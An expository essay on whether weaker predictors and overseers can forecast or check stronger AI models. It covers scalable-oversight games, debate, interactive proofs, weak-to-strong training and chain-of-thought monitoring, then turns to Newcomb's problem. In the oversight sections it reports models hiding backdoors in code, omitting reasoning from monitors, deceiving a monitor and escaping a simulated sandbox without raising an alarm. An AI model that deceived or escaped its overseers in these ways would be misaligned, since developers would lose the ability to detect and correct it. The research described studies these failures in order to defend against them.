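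*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models were more predictable for a certain kind of decision, so stronger targets are not always harder to predict. The paper compared models' estimates of how likely something was with the choices they made. More capable models behaved more as if they had a definite probability in mind and acted whenever it passed some threshold.

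This makes them easier to predict in new situations. Suppose a model assigns an event a 70 per cent chance and chooses bets to maximise its expected winnings. It should accept a bet that is profitable if the event's chance is above 60 per cent, and refuse one that requires a chance above 80 per cent. An observer who knows the estimate can forecast both choices without having seen the model bet. In the study, forecasts for unfamiliar kinds of decision were much less accurate for weaker models, whose choices were less consistent.

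The observer benefits from the target's competence, as it does when predicting strong chess players, but only if it knows what the target is trying to do and can find out what the target believes. The study's observers could see the models' answers to related questions. A model that deliberately gave misleading answers would be harder to forecast.

Predicting several agents at once is harder, even if each follows fixed rules. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders secretly and reveal them together. An agent considered several possible moves, and a language model forecast the board that would result from each. Considering more moves helped the agent win more territory when the language model had everyone's orders, but hardly helped when it didn't.

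The six opponents were copies of DipNet, a program that imitates human players and makes no random choices. A predictor with DipNet's code could have run it and learned their exact orders. Without the code, even a much more advanced model made poor forecasts. The agent's plans succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6 Sol than in the real game, so the simulated opponents were probably too easy to beat.

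### People's answers and choices

In 2025 Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's trial-by-trial choices in psychology experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) argues that models like this can learn shortcuts that work only for particular tasks. For example, if people in an experiment usually repeat a choice that was just rewarded, a model could score well by learning that habit, then fail in an experiment where people behave differently.

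Ye and colleagues built a model, Chiron, by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about a million human decisions, mostly answers to questionnaires. They also trained it to estimate personality traits and other psychological characteristics, hoping this would help it generalise. In the tests, a model saw some of a person's answers or writing and predicted answers that the researchers had held back.

| Predictor | All 29 subject areas | 25 areas in the training data, new people | Four new areas |
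|---|---|---|---|
| Chiron | 50.4% | 52.2% | 39.1% |
| Best model without this training | 41.8% | 42.5% | 37.0% |

The untuned Qwen model scored 38.2 per cent overall. Replacing it with the best of three much more advanced models, which included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, would have raised the score by 3.6 points, while fine-tuning it on human data raised it by 12.2 points.

Most of that gain depended on familiar questionnaires. Chiron's lead was nearly 10 points in areas it had trained on but only about 2 in new ones. Some of the gain may also come from learning which answers are popular rather than understanding the particular person. Ye and colleagues didn't compare Chiron with Centaur, so the results don't show whether Chiron avoids the weakness they see in Centaur.

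Ye and colleagues also tested forecasts about groups. They simulated participants in 15 experiments that Chiron hadn't trained on and compared the results with those from real people. Chiron got the direction of an experiment's effect right about 90 per cent of the time and estimated effect sizes far better than the untuned models did.

Those models tend to make simulated people too alike. Psychologists often measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the typical variation among individuals. If the averages differ by 1 point and individuals typically vary by 2, the effect is 0.5. A model with the right averages but a variation of only half a point will produce an effect of 2. Ye and colleagues' measure of error was 0.22 for Chiron and at least 1.25 for the more advanced models.

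### The penny-matching machines

Two machines from the 1950s predicted people's choices using almost no computing power. David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built them at Bell Labs, the research laboratory of the American telephone company, to play matching pennies against their colleagues. In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines*, Breazu, Volovici and colleagues (2020) describe how the machines worked and recreate them in software.

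Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations, according to whether the player won or lost the round before last, then repeated or changed the choice, and then won or lost the last round. For each situation, it stores what the player did next on the last two occasions. Suppose a player wins, repeats the choice and loses. If the player changed the choice the last two times this happened, the machine predicts another change. If the player changed once and repeated once, the machine guesses at random.

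Storing two bits for each of eight situations takes 16 bits of memory, far too little to guarantee a win against an opponent as complex as a person. But people choosing for themselves fall into habits, which are often simple enough to capture in 16 bits.

Breazu and colleagues report that the machines usually beat people. Their own program usually did too, although they consider its games against people too few and too variable to give reliable figures.

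The two machines also played each other. Hagelbarger's machine used the same eight situations but kept a running count for each, from −3 to +3, of whether it should have repeated or changed its move. How strictly it followed the count depended on whether it had been winning. It needed about twice as many relays, the electrical switches that stored its memory, yet Shannon's machine won about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Hagelbarger attributed the result to the smaller machine's agility. A count of +3 takes four contrary results to turn negative, whereas Shannon's machine can drop a forecast after one.

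Shannon's machine won all ten of the 200-round games that Breazu and colleagues simulated, by an average of 113 rounds to 87. After 50 rounds, the average score was only 27 to 23, because neither machine had enough data yet to forecast well.

More memory helped when a program used it to find longer patterns. Breazu and colleagues wrote a program that stores the whole game and looks for the longest recent sequence that has occurred before. In matches totaling 2,000 rounds, it beat Shannon's machine by an average of 114 rounds to 86 and never based a forecast on a sequence longer than five.

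## What can a weaker overseer know about a stronger model?

Shannon's machine beat people at matching pennies by guessing right a little more than half the time. An overseer, a person or model that judges or watches another model's behaviour, usually has to be right much more often, because one harmful action can outweigh thousands of useful ones. The overseer may also have far less computing power than the model it oversees.

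The time hierarchy theorem implies that no overseer can forecast every action of every program with a sufficiently larger time budget. If an overseer could, it would be able to solve, within its own smaller budget, every problem those programs can solve, but the theorem guarantees that some of those problems take longer. A stronger target may also be able to compute what a weaker overseer will say.

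The theorem doesn't show that any particular model is hard to forecast. Even without exact forecasts, an overseer may do well enough by forecasting the result, checking the model's work, or refusing whatever it can't check.

### Forecasting the result

A novice watching a grandmaster play an amateur can't predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. The Elo system rates chess players on their past results and uses the ratings to forecast scores. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 200 points gives about 76 per cent, 400 points about 91 per cent, and 800 points about 99 per cent. The novice doesn't need to understand chess to use the formula, because the ratings summarise many earlier games.

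For agents that make independent attempts at a task and submit their best, the 91 per cent follows from computing power alone. Suppose two such agents work in exactly the same way, but one has time for ten attempts and the other for one. Barring ties, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first agent wins 10 times out of 11. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a yardstick for AI agents. With independent attempts, ten times as much computing is worth exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the task. An agent that gains less from a tenfold increase is using the extra computing less efficiently than repeated attempts would.

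An overseer may be confident that a model will get a program to pass its tests, but not know whether the model will repair the program or tamper with the tests, which may matter most to the overseer. The overseer also has to know what the model is trying to do, since a grandmaster who has been bribed to lose will probably lose. If the model is working against the overseer, the overseer is the weaker player, and a 400-point Elo gap leaves it with about a 9 per cent chance of winning.

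### Measuring the effect of the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how overseers fare in games between language models. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers (the Guards) discuss which player is the secret killer and vote to remove a suspect, while the killer removes villagers at night.
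- **Debate:** Two Houdinis defend opposite answers to a question, and the Guard judges which is right.
- **Backdoor Code:** The Houdini hides a flaw in a program that still passes its normal tests, and the Guard inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** An AI at a fictional company tries to escape over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides whether it escaped.

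The researchers calculated two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They compared both with the model's Chatbot Arena rating, which they used as a rough measure of general ability.

They expected general ability to help only between the level where a model can first play a game and the level where it plays perfectly. They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11 or 16 on every turn wins however clever the opponent is. Models improved with general ability until they found this strategy, and then stopped improving. In a game like this, a stronger opponent has no advantage over a weak overseer that knows the strategy.

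The oversight games didn't have such a simple solution. More capable models were better Guards in Debate and Wargames but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia they improved in both roles, though faster as Guards. In Backdoor Code they improved faster as Houdinis, mainly because they wrote working backdoors more often, though these backdoors were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues then used the fitted ratings to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability:

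| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These estimates already assume the overseer can work in stages if that improves its chances. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. For example, if the final target is 800 points above the first overseer, each point of general ability is worth a point in the game, and the game favours the Guard by 600 points when the two sides are equally able, then the Guard is 200 points behind in a single stage and has a 24 per cent chance of success. With four equal stages, it is 400 points ahead in each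 and has a 91 per cent chance per stage, or about 68 per cent overall. But if the game favours neither side, adding stages lowers the overall chance. With a 400-point gap, it falls from 9 per cent in one stage to 6 per cent in two.

The method therefore depends on finding tasks that favour the overseer. It also assumes that success at one stage produces a model that can be trusted at the next, and that the stages are independent. An early mistake might instead make later ones more likely. Engels and colleagues tested only single stages. Their models date from early 2025 or before and were following instructions to deceive, so the percentages may be a poor guide to today's systems. The experiments do show that the same gap in general ability can matter much more in one task than in another.

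### Checking a claim

An overseer is in a stronger position if it can make the model prove what it says, because checking a given answer or proof can be far easier than forecasting it. In August 2026, OpenAI's model Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model also wrote each argument in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify. Lean could check these proofs even though it could never have forecast them. As thezvi points out, a Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the result is the one its author says it is. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that it means what the mathematicians intended.

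Some proofs are too long for an overseer to read. In an interactive proof, the overseer, called the verifier, instead questions a prover and chooses some of the questions at random. The verifier has limited time, while the prover may have unlimited computing power and may lie. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and any prover must have at most a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

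The sum-check protocol shows how this is possible. Suppose a prover claims that 2x + y + 3xy sums to 10 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 2 + 1 + 6 = 9.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in x that gives the total over both values of y. The correct formula is 7x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. To support its claim, the prover must send a false one, such as 8x + 1, whose values add up to 10.
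2. The verifier picks a random value of x, say 5. The two formulas describe different straight lines, so they can agree at no more than one value. The prover's formula gives 41 at x = 5, but the correct total there is 36.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 5. The correct formula is 16y + 10, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. The prover needs a total of 41, so it sends another false formula, such as 21y + 10.
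4. The verifier picks a random value of y, say 3, and works out the original expression at x = 5 and y = 3. It gets 58, while the prover's formula gives 73, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The verifier could have added four terms itself. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> terms, but the verifier needs only 100 rounds and one evaluation of the expression. If no variable appears to a higher power than one, and the verifier picks each value at random from 10<sup>18</sup> possibilities, it accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>. The full protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers short. Computing power doesn't help the prover cheat, because the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

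Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised this protocol. Adi Shamir built on it to prove that interactive proofs can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve using memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. The best known methods for many of these problems take exponential time, which the prover may need but the verifier does not. However, the verifier needs an exact mathematical statement of the question, and nobody has one for whether a plan is harmful.

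### Debate

Debate is meant to extend this kind of checking to questions that need human judgement. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two strong models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge decides which model won.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a trillion-step computation that uses little memory. One debater states what the memory contains halfway through. The other says which half contains a mistake, and they do the same with that half. After about 40 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it against the rules.

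Without help, a judge limited to polynomial time can solve only the problems in P. If one model gives it a written argument to check, it can handle the problems in NP, whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. *AI safety via debate* proves that a debate of polynomial length, with optimal play on both sides, lets such a judge settle every problem in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for these problems, the number of transcript bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

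Optimal play is a demanding assumption, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei call their complexity results only analogies. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest debater can exploit an honest one with limited computing power. In one example, a huge number is the product of two primes. Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and will probably direct the judge to a range where the claim is true. Obfuscated arguments like this also arose in earlier experiments with debate.

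One solution, called doubly-efficient debate, makes the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which gives up much of debate's efficiency. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' new protocol, a prover divides its claim into parts, and an estimator gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a human judge settles the last bet.

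Suppose the prover divides the possible factors into five ranges, and neither side knows which one contains the smaller prime. The estimator gives each claim of "no factor here" an 80 per cent chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these figures is too low, it gains 0.2 when the claim is true and loses 0.8 when it is false. Because the claim is true four times out of five, the gains and losses cancel on average. To gain on average, the prover would have to find a claim whose chance the estimator has misjudged, and its own obfuscation prevents it from doing so.

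Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average profit from false claims close to zero without needing vastly more computing power than the prover. An honest prover is guaranteed a profit if it can answer every question that comes up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't produce a large doubt about the whole.

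The paper illustrates stability with medical studies. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works. Overturning 100 of the 400 would remove the majority. If each of the 400 has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least 100 are wrong is at most 4 per cent, even if their errors are closely linked. A proof with 600 essential steps is much less stable, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step may leave no confidence in the conclusion.

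In the theorem's bound, the estimator's work rises steeply for complicated arguments. Each additional part per round multiplies the work by at least eight. To keep the same accuracy, each additional round multiplies it by about 16 if the argument is as stable as the drug example, and by more if it is less stable. The theorem also covers only the best strategies for the game, and ordinary training may not find them. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability after the researchers found an error in the main theorem.

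### Refusing what the overseer cannot assess

Prover-estimator debate rejects a correct argument if the prover can't find a stable way to make it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish correct but unstable arguments from false ones. An overseer can apply the same rule to actions and approve only those it can show to be safe.

If programs have enough more time than their overseer, the overseer can block every harmful action only if it would also refuse some harmless ones. It could, for example, refuse everything. An overseer that blocked every harmful action and approved every harmless one would be correctly forecasting whether each program was about to do harm, which the hierarchy theorem rules out.

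Suppose a model proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the overseer can fully assess 700, including 4 of the harmful ones. If it approves only the actions it can tell are harmless, it approves 696 and refuses 304. This blocks all 10 harmful actions but also 294 harmless ones. If the model improves and the overseer doesn't, the overseer will probably be able to assess fewer actions. It may then refuse the ones that made the stronger model worth using, as a novice would by vetoing every grandmaster move they couldn't follow.

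The model can lessen this problem by supplying more evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large change to a program. The reviewer may be unable to find a bug, but can often tell where one is likely and ask for tests there. No single test has to prove that the program works, as long as the tests together make it likely. Writing them takes the model extra time, but the reviewer no longer has to choose between trusting the code and rejecting it.

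### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer that can't predict what a model will do may still be able to train it. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong models on answers from weaker ones and found that the students could outperform their teachers. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. It interests safety researchers because the weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise models more capable than they are, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains. *DC-W2S* (2026) attributes the effect to the strong model's better internal representations.

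For example, suppose a weak teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative to train a strong model, and gets 800 right, with mistakes scattered at random. The strong model can already distinguish the two kinds of review, so it only has to learn that this is the distinction the teacher wants. It can then label nearly all the reviews correctly. But if the 200 mistakes are all sarcastic reviews that the teacher took literally, a strong model that recognises sarcasm may learn to copy the mistake.

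*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this account. It tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points during pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Students began to outperform their teachers fairly suddenly, and only after enough pre-training. In the paper's mathematical model, a student first improves on its teacher, then stops improving at a level set by the teacher's systematic errors.

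Researchers have since looked for ways to pass on less of the teacher's weakness. *Trust Functions* (2026) tries to estimate which of the teacher's labels can be trusted before the student trains on them. *Allspark* (2026) describes several methods that transfer only what the weak model learned from some training, rather than all of its behaviour. One of them compares a small model before and after training and uses the difference to steer a large model. In the simplest version, if training doubled the small model's odds of choosing one word over another, the method would double the large model's odds too. The large model would otherwise keep its own knowledge.

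The researchers in these experiments know the correct answers, so when student and teacher disagree, they can tell whether the student has improved on the teacher or misunderstood it. Real overseers may not know the answers, and would then have to settle a disagreement with a stronger student some other way, for example by checking a proof or judging a debate.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This gives the overseer information that would otherwise take more computation to get. If a target spends a trillion steps choosing a plan and then writes the plan down, the overseer can read it in far fewer steps than it would need to simulate the target. The overseer can also train a classifier on the model's internal activity, but written reasoning is in a language the overseer already understands.

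OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much this helps. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour, so it treats oversight as a forecasting problem. The researchers built 13 evaluations of three kinds, with 24 test environments. Some changed the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and tested whether a monitor could tell that the change had affected the answer. Others used problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify which one the model had followed. In the rest, the monitor had to predict something measurable, such as whether the model had cheated on a coding task.

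In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Giving a monitor more time to think also helped, especially when it could read the reasoning. So a weaker overseer can partly make up for its disadvantage by thinking longer, if it has something informative to read.

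OpenAI also found that developers can get some of this information by using a smaller model that reasons for longer. It can nearly match a larger model that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing or slightly lower ability this involves a "monitorability tax". Developers can also ask the model follow-up questions, such as whether it relied on a hint. The reasoning it wrote before replying was more informative than the replies.

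Written reasoning can help an overseer only if the important part of the computation appears in the text. A person who can solve a hard problem mentally leaves no working for others to read, unlike someone who needs paper. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

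The clearest change is in how well models solve mathematics problems without writing any working. AISI tested this with problems rated by how long each would take a strong competition student. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take the student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving out of their reasoning what researchers told them to omit, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI doesn't have figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

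An overseer that can no longer read a model's reasoning has to rely on its actions, and those are becoming less reliable evidence too. In one AISI test, a monitor saw only the actions of models that were told to break out of a weakly protected simulated environment. Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of its runs, even with its safeguards switched off. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

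In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of such changes. They measured how well models could reason without writing anything down and how well models could control the content of their written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text after pre-training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture improved it too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text written by other models could each increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

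These measures are indirect, because a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so. They are compatible with the 2025 finding that reinforcement learning, at the scale OpenAI then used, did little harm to monitorability. But if better pre-training improves unwritten reasoning, developers can't avoid the problem just by changing the later stages of training. Wang and colleagues expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

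Developers may be able to counteract some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its own output. Suppose a monitor initially assigns equal probability to a safe and an unsafe answer, which is one bit of uncertainty. If its confidence rises to 90 per cent after reading the reasoning, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. The training doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't directly teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

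Bakker, Anwar and their co-authors tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because the model had learned to deceive a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. The method also made it easier to predict unsafe answers from the reasoning of models that nobody had tampered with. However, reasoning that accurately signals what a model will do may still be misleading about why.

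## What does a Newcomb predictor need, and what if the agent is stronger?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can gain a large sum if a predictor correctly expects it to turn down a smaller one, whereas an avoider gains by escaping prediction. William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969.

The agent faces two boxes. The open box contains $1,000, and the closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice and put the million in the closed box only if it forecast one-boxing. The agent knows these rules but not the forecast.

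| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) quotes Nozick's remark that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but people "seem to divide almost evenly" over what it is. Newcomb, who wrote several papers with Benford, said he would take only the closed box.

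One argument treats the choice as evidence about the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice an agent makes. One-boxers then get $900,000 on average, and two-boxers get $101,000. More generally, if the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth more when

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

This is true whenever p is above 0.5005. By this reasoning, an agent should one-box even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss, provided it clears that threshold.

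However, a predictor's overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 90 agents in 100 one-box, and a predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody. It is right 90 per cent of the time, but every closed box contains the million, so the two-boxers do better. One-boxing is worth more only if the percentage of one-boxers predicted correctly and the percentage of two-boxers predicted correctly add up to more than 100.1. In this example they are 100 and 0, which add up to only 100.

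The other argument is that the closed box is already full or empty, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case. A friend who could see inside the closed box and wanted the agent to be as rich as possible would always recommend taking both. This is the view of causal decision theory, on which agents should choose the action with the best effects. Causal decision theorists can accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but they object to treating a sign of something good as a way of bringing it about. People who visit a doctor are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but cancelling an appointment doesn't make anyone healthier. Similarly, one-boxing is evidence that the closed box is full but doesn't cause it to be full.

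Wolpert and Benford think the two arguments describe different games. In the first, the predictor's method fixes how likely each forecast is for each choice, and the agent controls only how likely it is to make each choice. In the second, the forecast and the choice are statistically independent, so they match only by luck. No game fits both descriptions if the predictor does better than chance, and Wolpert and Benford conclude that the paradox comes from not specifying which game is meant.

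A causal decision theorist can accept that the forecast and the choice are correlated. They may match 90 per cent of the time because both depend on what the agent was like yesterday, even though today's choice has no effect on the forecast. Causal and evidential decision theorists can therefore agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about which of them should guide a choice.

### Three ways to make the forecast

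The usual description of Newcomb's problem doesn't say how the predictor works. Pollock (2009), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, argues that this leaves the standard arguments incomplete. He thinks that considering the predictor's method gives a more complete argument, which supports a form of causal decision theory.

A predictor with the agent's code, its inputs and enough time can simulate the agent before filling the box, and will then be right every time unless the agent uses hidden random bits.

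Simulation may also change what causal decision theory recommends. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* suggests that an agent facing a predictor that simulates it should consider that it might itself be the simulation. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is the simulation, one-boxing has a 50 per cent chance of gaining the real agent $1 million and a 50 per cent chance of costing it $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the chance of being the simulation is above about 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings and that it can't tell which one it is.

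The argument gives no reason to one-box against a predictor that never runs a copy of the agent. Such a predictor might instead reason about the agent's general design. Suppose the agent's code contains the rule "if the contents of the boxes are already fixed, take everything". A predictor that finds this rule, and can show that the agent will apply it, can predict in a few steps that the agent will two-box, even if the agent takes a trillion steps to decide.

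The third kind of predictor uses data about the agent or others like it. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, gives the example of a philosopher who has put the problem to generations of students and become good at guessing new students' answers. In Hoang's version of the problem, the predictor uses its data to estimate the probability that Alice will one-box. It then tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to put the million in the closed box. If the estimate is 60 per cent, the box has a 60 per cent chance of containing the million.

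Alice can't be sure what she will do either. Hoang separates the part of her that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, and the belief-forming part has imperfect knowledge of the other. He assumes the predictor starts with the same beliefs as Alice and has all her data, perhaps more. Whether one-boxing is better then depends on how much she expects any extra data to move the predictor's estimate away from hers.

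Suppose Alice gives herself a 50 per cent chance of one-boxing, and thinks the extra data are equally likely to raise or lower the predictor's estimate by a certain amount:

| Predictor's estimate | Chance of the million if she one-boxes | Chance of the million if she two-boxes | Better choice, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for certain | 50% | 50% | Two-boxing, by $1,000 |
| 49% or 51% | 50.02% | 49.98% | Two-boxing, by $600 |
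| 40% or 60% | 52% | 48% | One-boxing, by $39,000 |
| 1% or 99% | 98.02% | 1.98% | One-boxing, by $959,400 |

Hoang proves a general rule. Let p be Alice's own probability of one-boxing, and let σ² be the variance of the predictor's estimate, which is the average squared distance between that estimate and p. If the open box contains r and the closed box may contain R, Alice should prefer to one-box exactly when

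r/R ≤ σ²/(p(1 − p))

With the usual prizes, the left side is 0.001. If p is one half and the estimate will be either 40 or 60 per cent, the right side is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. With the same p, the two sides are equal when σ² is 0.00025. Alice's chance of finding the million if she one-boxes is then 50.05 per cent, the same threshold as before.

If the predictor has only the data Alice has, she already knows its estimate. She learns nothing new about the closed box from her choice, so she should take both boxes. A predictor with the same data can still put her at a disadvantage in other games. Hoang imagines ten closed boxes, of which Alice may take one. The predictor puts a prize in the first box that, according to her data, she has at most a 10 per cent chance of choosing. Alice can work out which box it is, yet she still gives herself at least a 90 per cent chance of choosing a different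 one.

If Alice has more data than the predictor, she should two-box, provided her choice tells her nothing about how the coin landed. Hoang leaves open what she should do when each side has data the other lacks, though he expects more data on the predictor's side to favour one-boxing. He also assumes that both sides draw every conclusion their data allow, without running out of time. In practice, an agent with all the predictor's data may be too slow to work out the forecast. If it is fast enough, it can find out what is in the closed box before it chooses.

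### When the agent can see into the closed box

In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The agent can see the contents, so treating its choice as evidence no longer favours one-boxing. As *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* notes, both evidential and causal decision theory are therefore supposed to recommend taking both boxes. The predictor foresees this, so agents who follow either theory don't become millionaires. They could do better by committing to one-box, but only before they see the contents.

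Drescher gives precise rules for this version in *Good and Real*. The predictor simulates what the agent would do if it saw the million, and puts the million in the box only if the simulated agent one-boxes. Suppose an agent two-boxes when it sees the million and one-boxes when it sees an empty box. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing. This doesn't prove the predictor wrong, because the predictor forecast only how the agent would respond to a full box.

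An agent that can run the predictor can learn the forecast without transparent boxes. In April 2010 Drescher proposed a problem called "agent simulates predictor", which he had distilled from similar cases by Wei Dai and others. The agent knows the predictor's code and has far more computing power than the predictor, so it runs the code and learns the forecast. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, so the agent takes both.

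The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can infer from the agent's design that the agent will run the predictor's code, treat the result as fixed, and then take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent with less computing power might not have been able to work out the forecast, and could have earned $1 million.

The problem is especially awkward for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Dai had proposed partly to deal with cases like Newcomb's. A UDT agent works out what would logically follow if its program returned each possible action, then chooses the action with the best result. Against a predictor that runs a copy of it, the agent can prove that if it one-boxes, the copy does too and the closed box will contain the million, so it one-boxes. But if it has already calculated that the closed box is empty, it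 seems to get nothing by one-boxing.

### Two formal models

Vladimir Slepnev's model makes this argument exact. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, and each has a different advantage. One uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, but checks only proofs up to a large length N. The other uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and can search all of its proofs, however long. No ordinary program could finish that search, so the model allows a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program will ever stop.

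ZFC is the stronger system. In particular, it can prove that PA never proves anything false about whole numbers.

The predictor looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, and stops at the first it finds. It fills the closed box only if it has proved that the agent one-boxes. The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action from the first proof it finds, and two-boxes if it finds none.

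Suppose first that the agent has ZFC and the limited search, while the predictor has PA and the unlimited one.

1. The agent's search is finite, so it must end in a choice. PA can prove what that choice is, because a list of every step the agent takes is itself a proof.
2. ZFC can prove that such a PA proof exists, and that whatever PA proves about the agent is true. It therefore has a short proof that the predictor's forecast will be correct.
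3. It follows that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If N is large enough, the agent finds this proof.
4. The agent can't have found a proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 on its first pass. It would then have two-boxed, the predictor would have foreseen this, and the payoff would have been $1,000. ZFC would have contradicted itself.
5. The agent one-boxes, the predictor proves that it will, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

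The agent proves only that the forecast will match its choice, without working out the forecast separately. This is why people also call the arrangement "agent trusts predictor".

If the agent and predictor swap methods, the agent can search all of PA's proofs, and the predictor can search ZFC's proofs only up to length N.

1. The predictor's search is now the finite one, so PA can prove what it forecasts by listing its steps. The agent can find every PA proof, so it can find out whether the closed box is full.
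2. If the box is full, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent finds this on its first pass and two-boxes.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that two-boxing yields $1,000. The agent can't find a proof that one-boxing yields more, because it would then one-box and get nothing, and PA would have proved something false. So it two-boxes here too.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it, concludes that the agent will two-box, and leaves the closed box empty.

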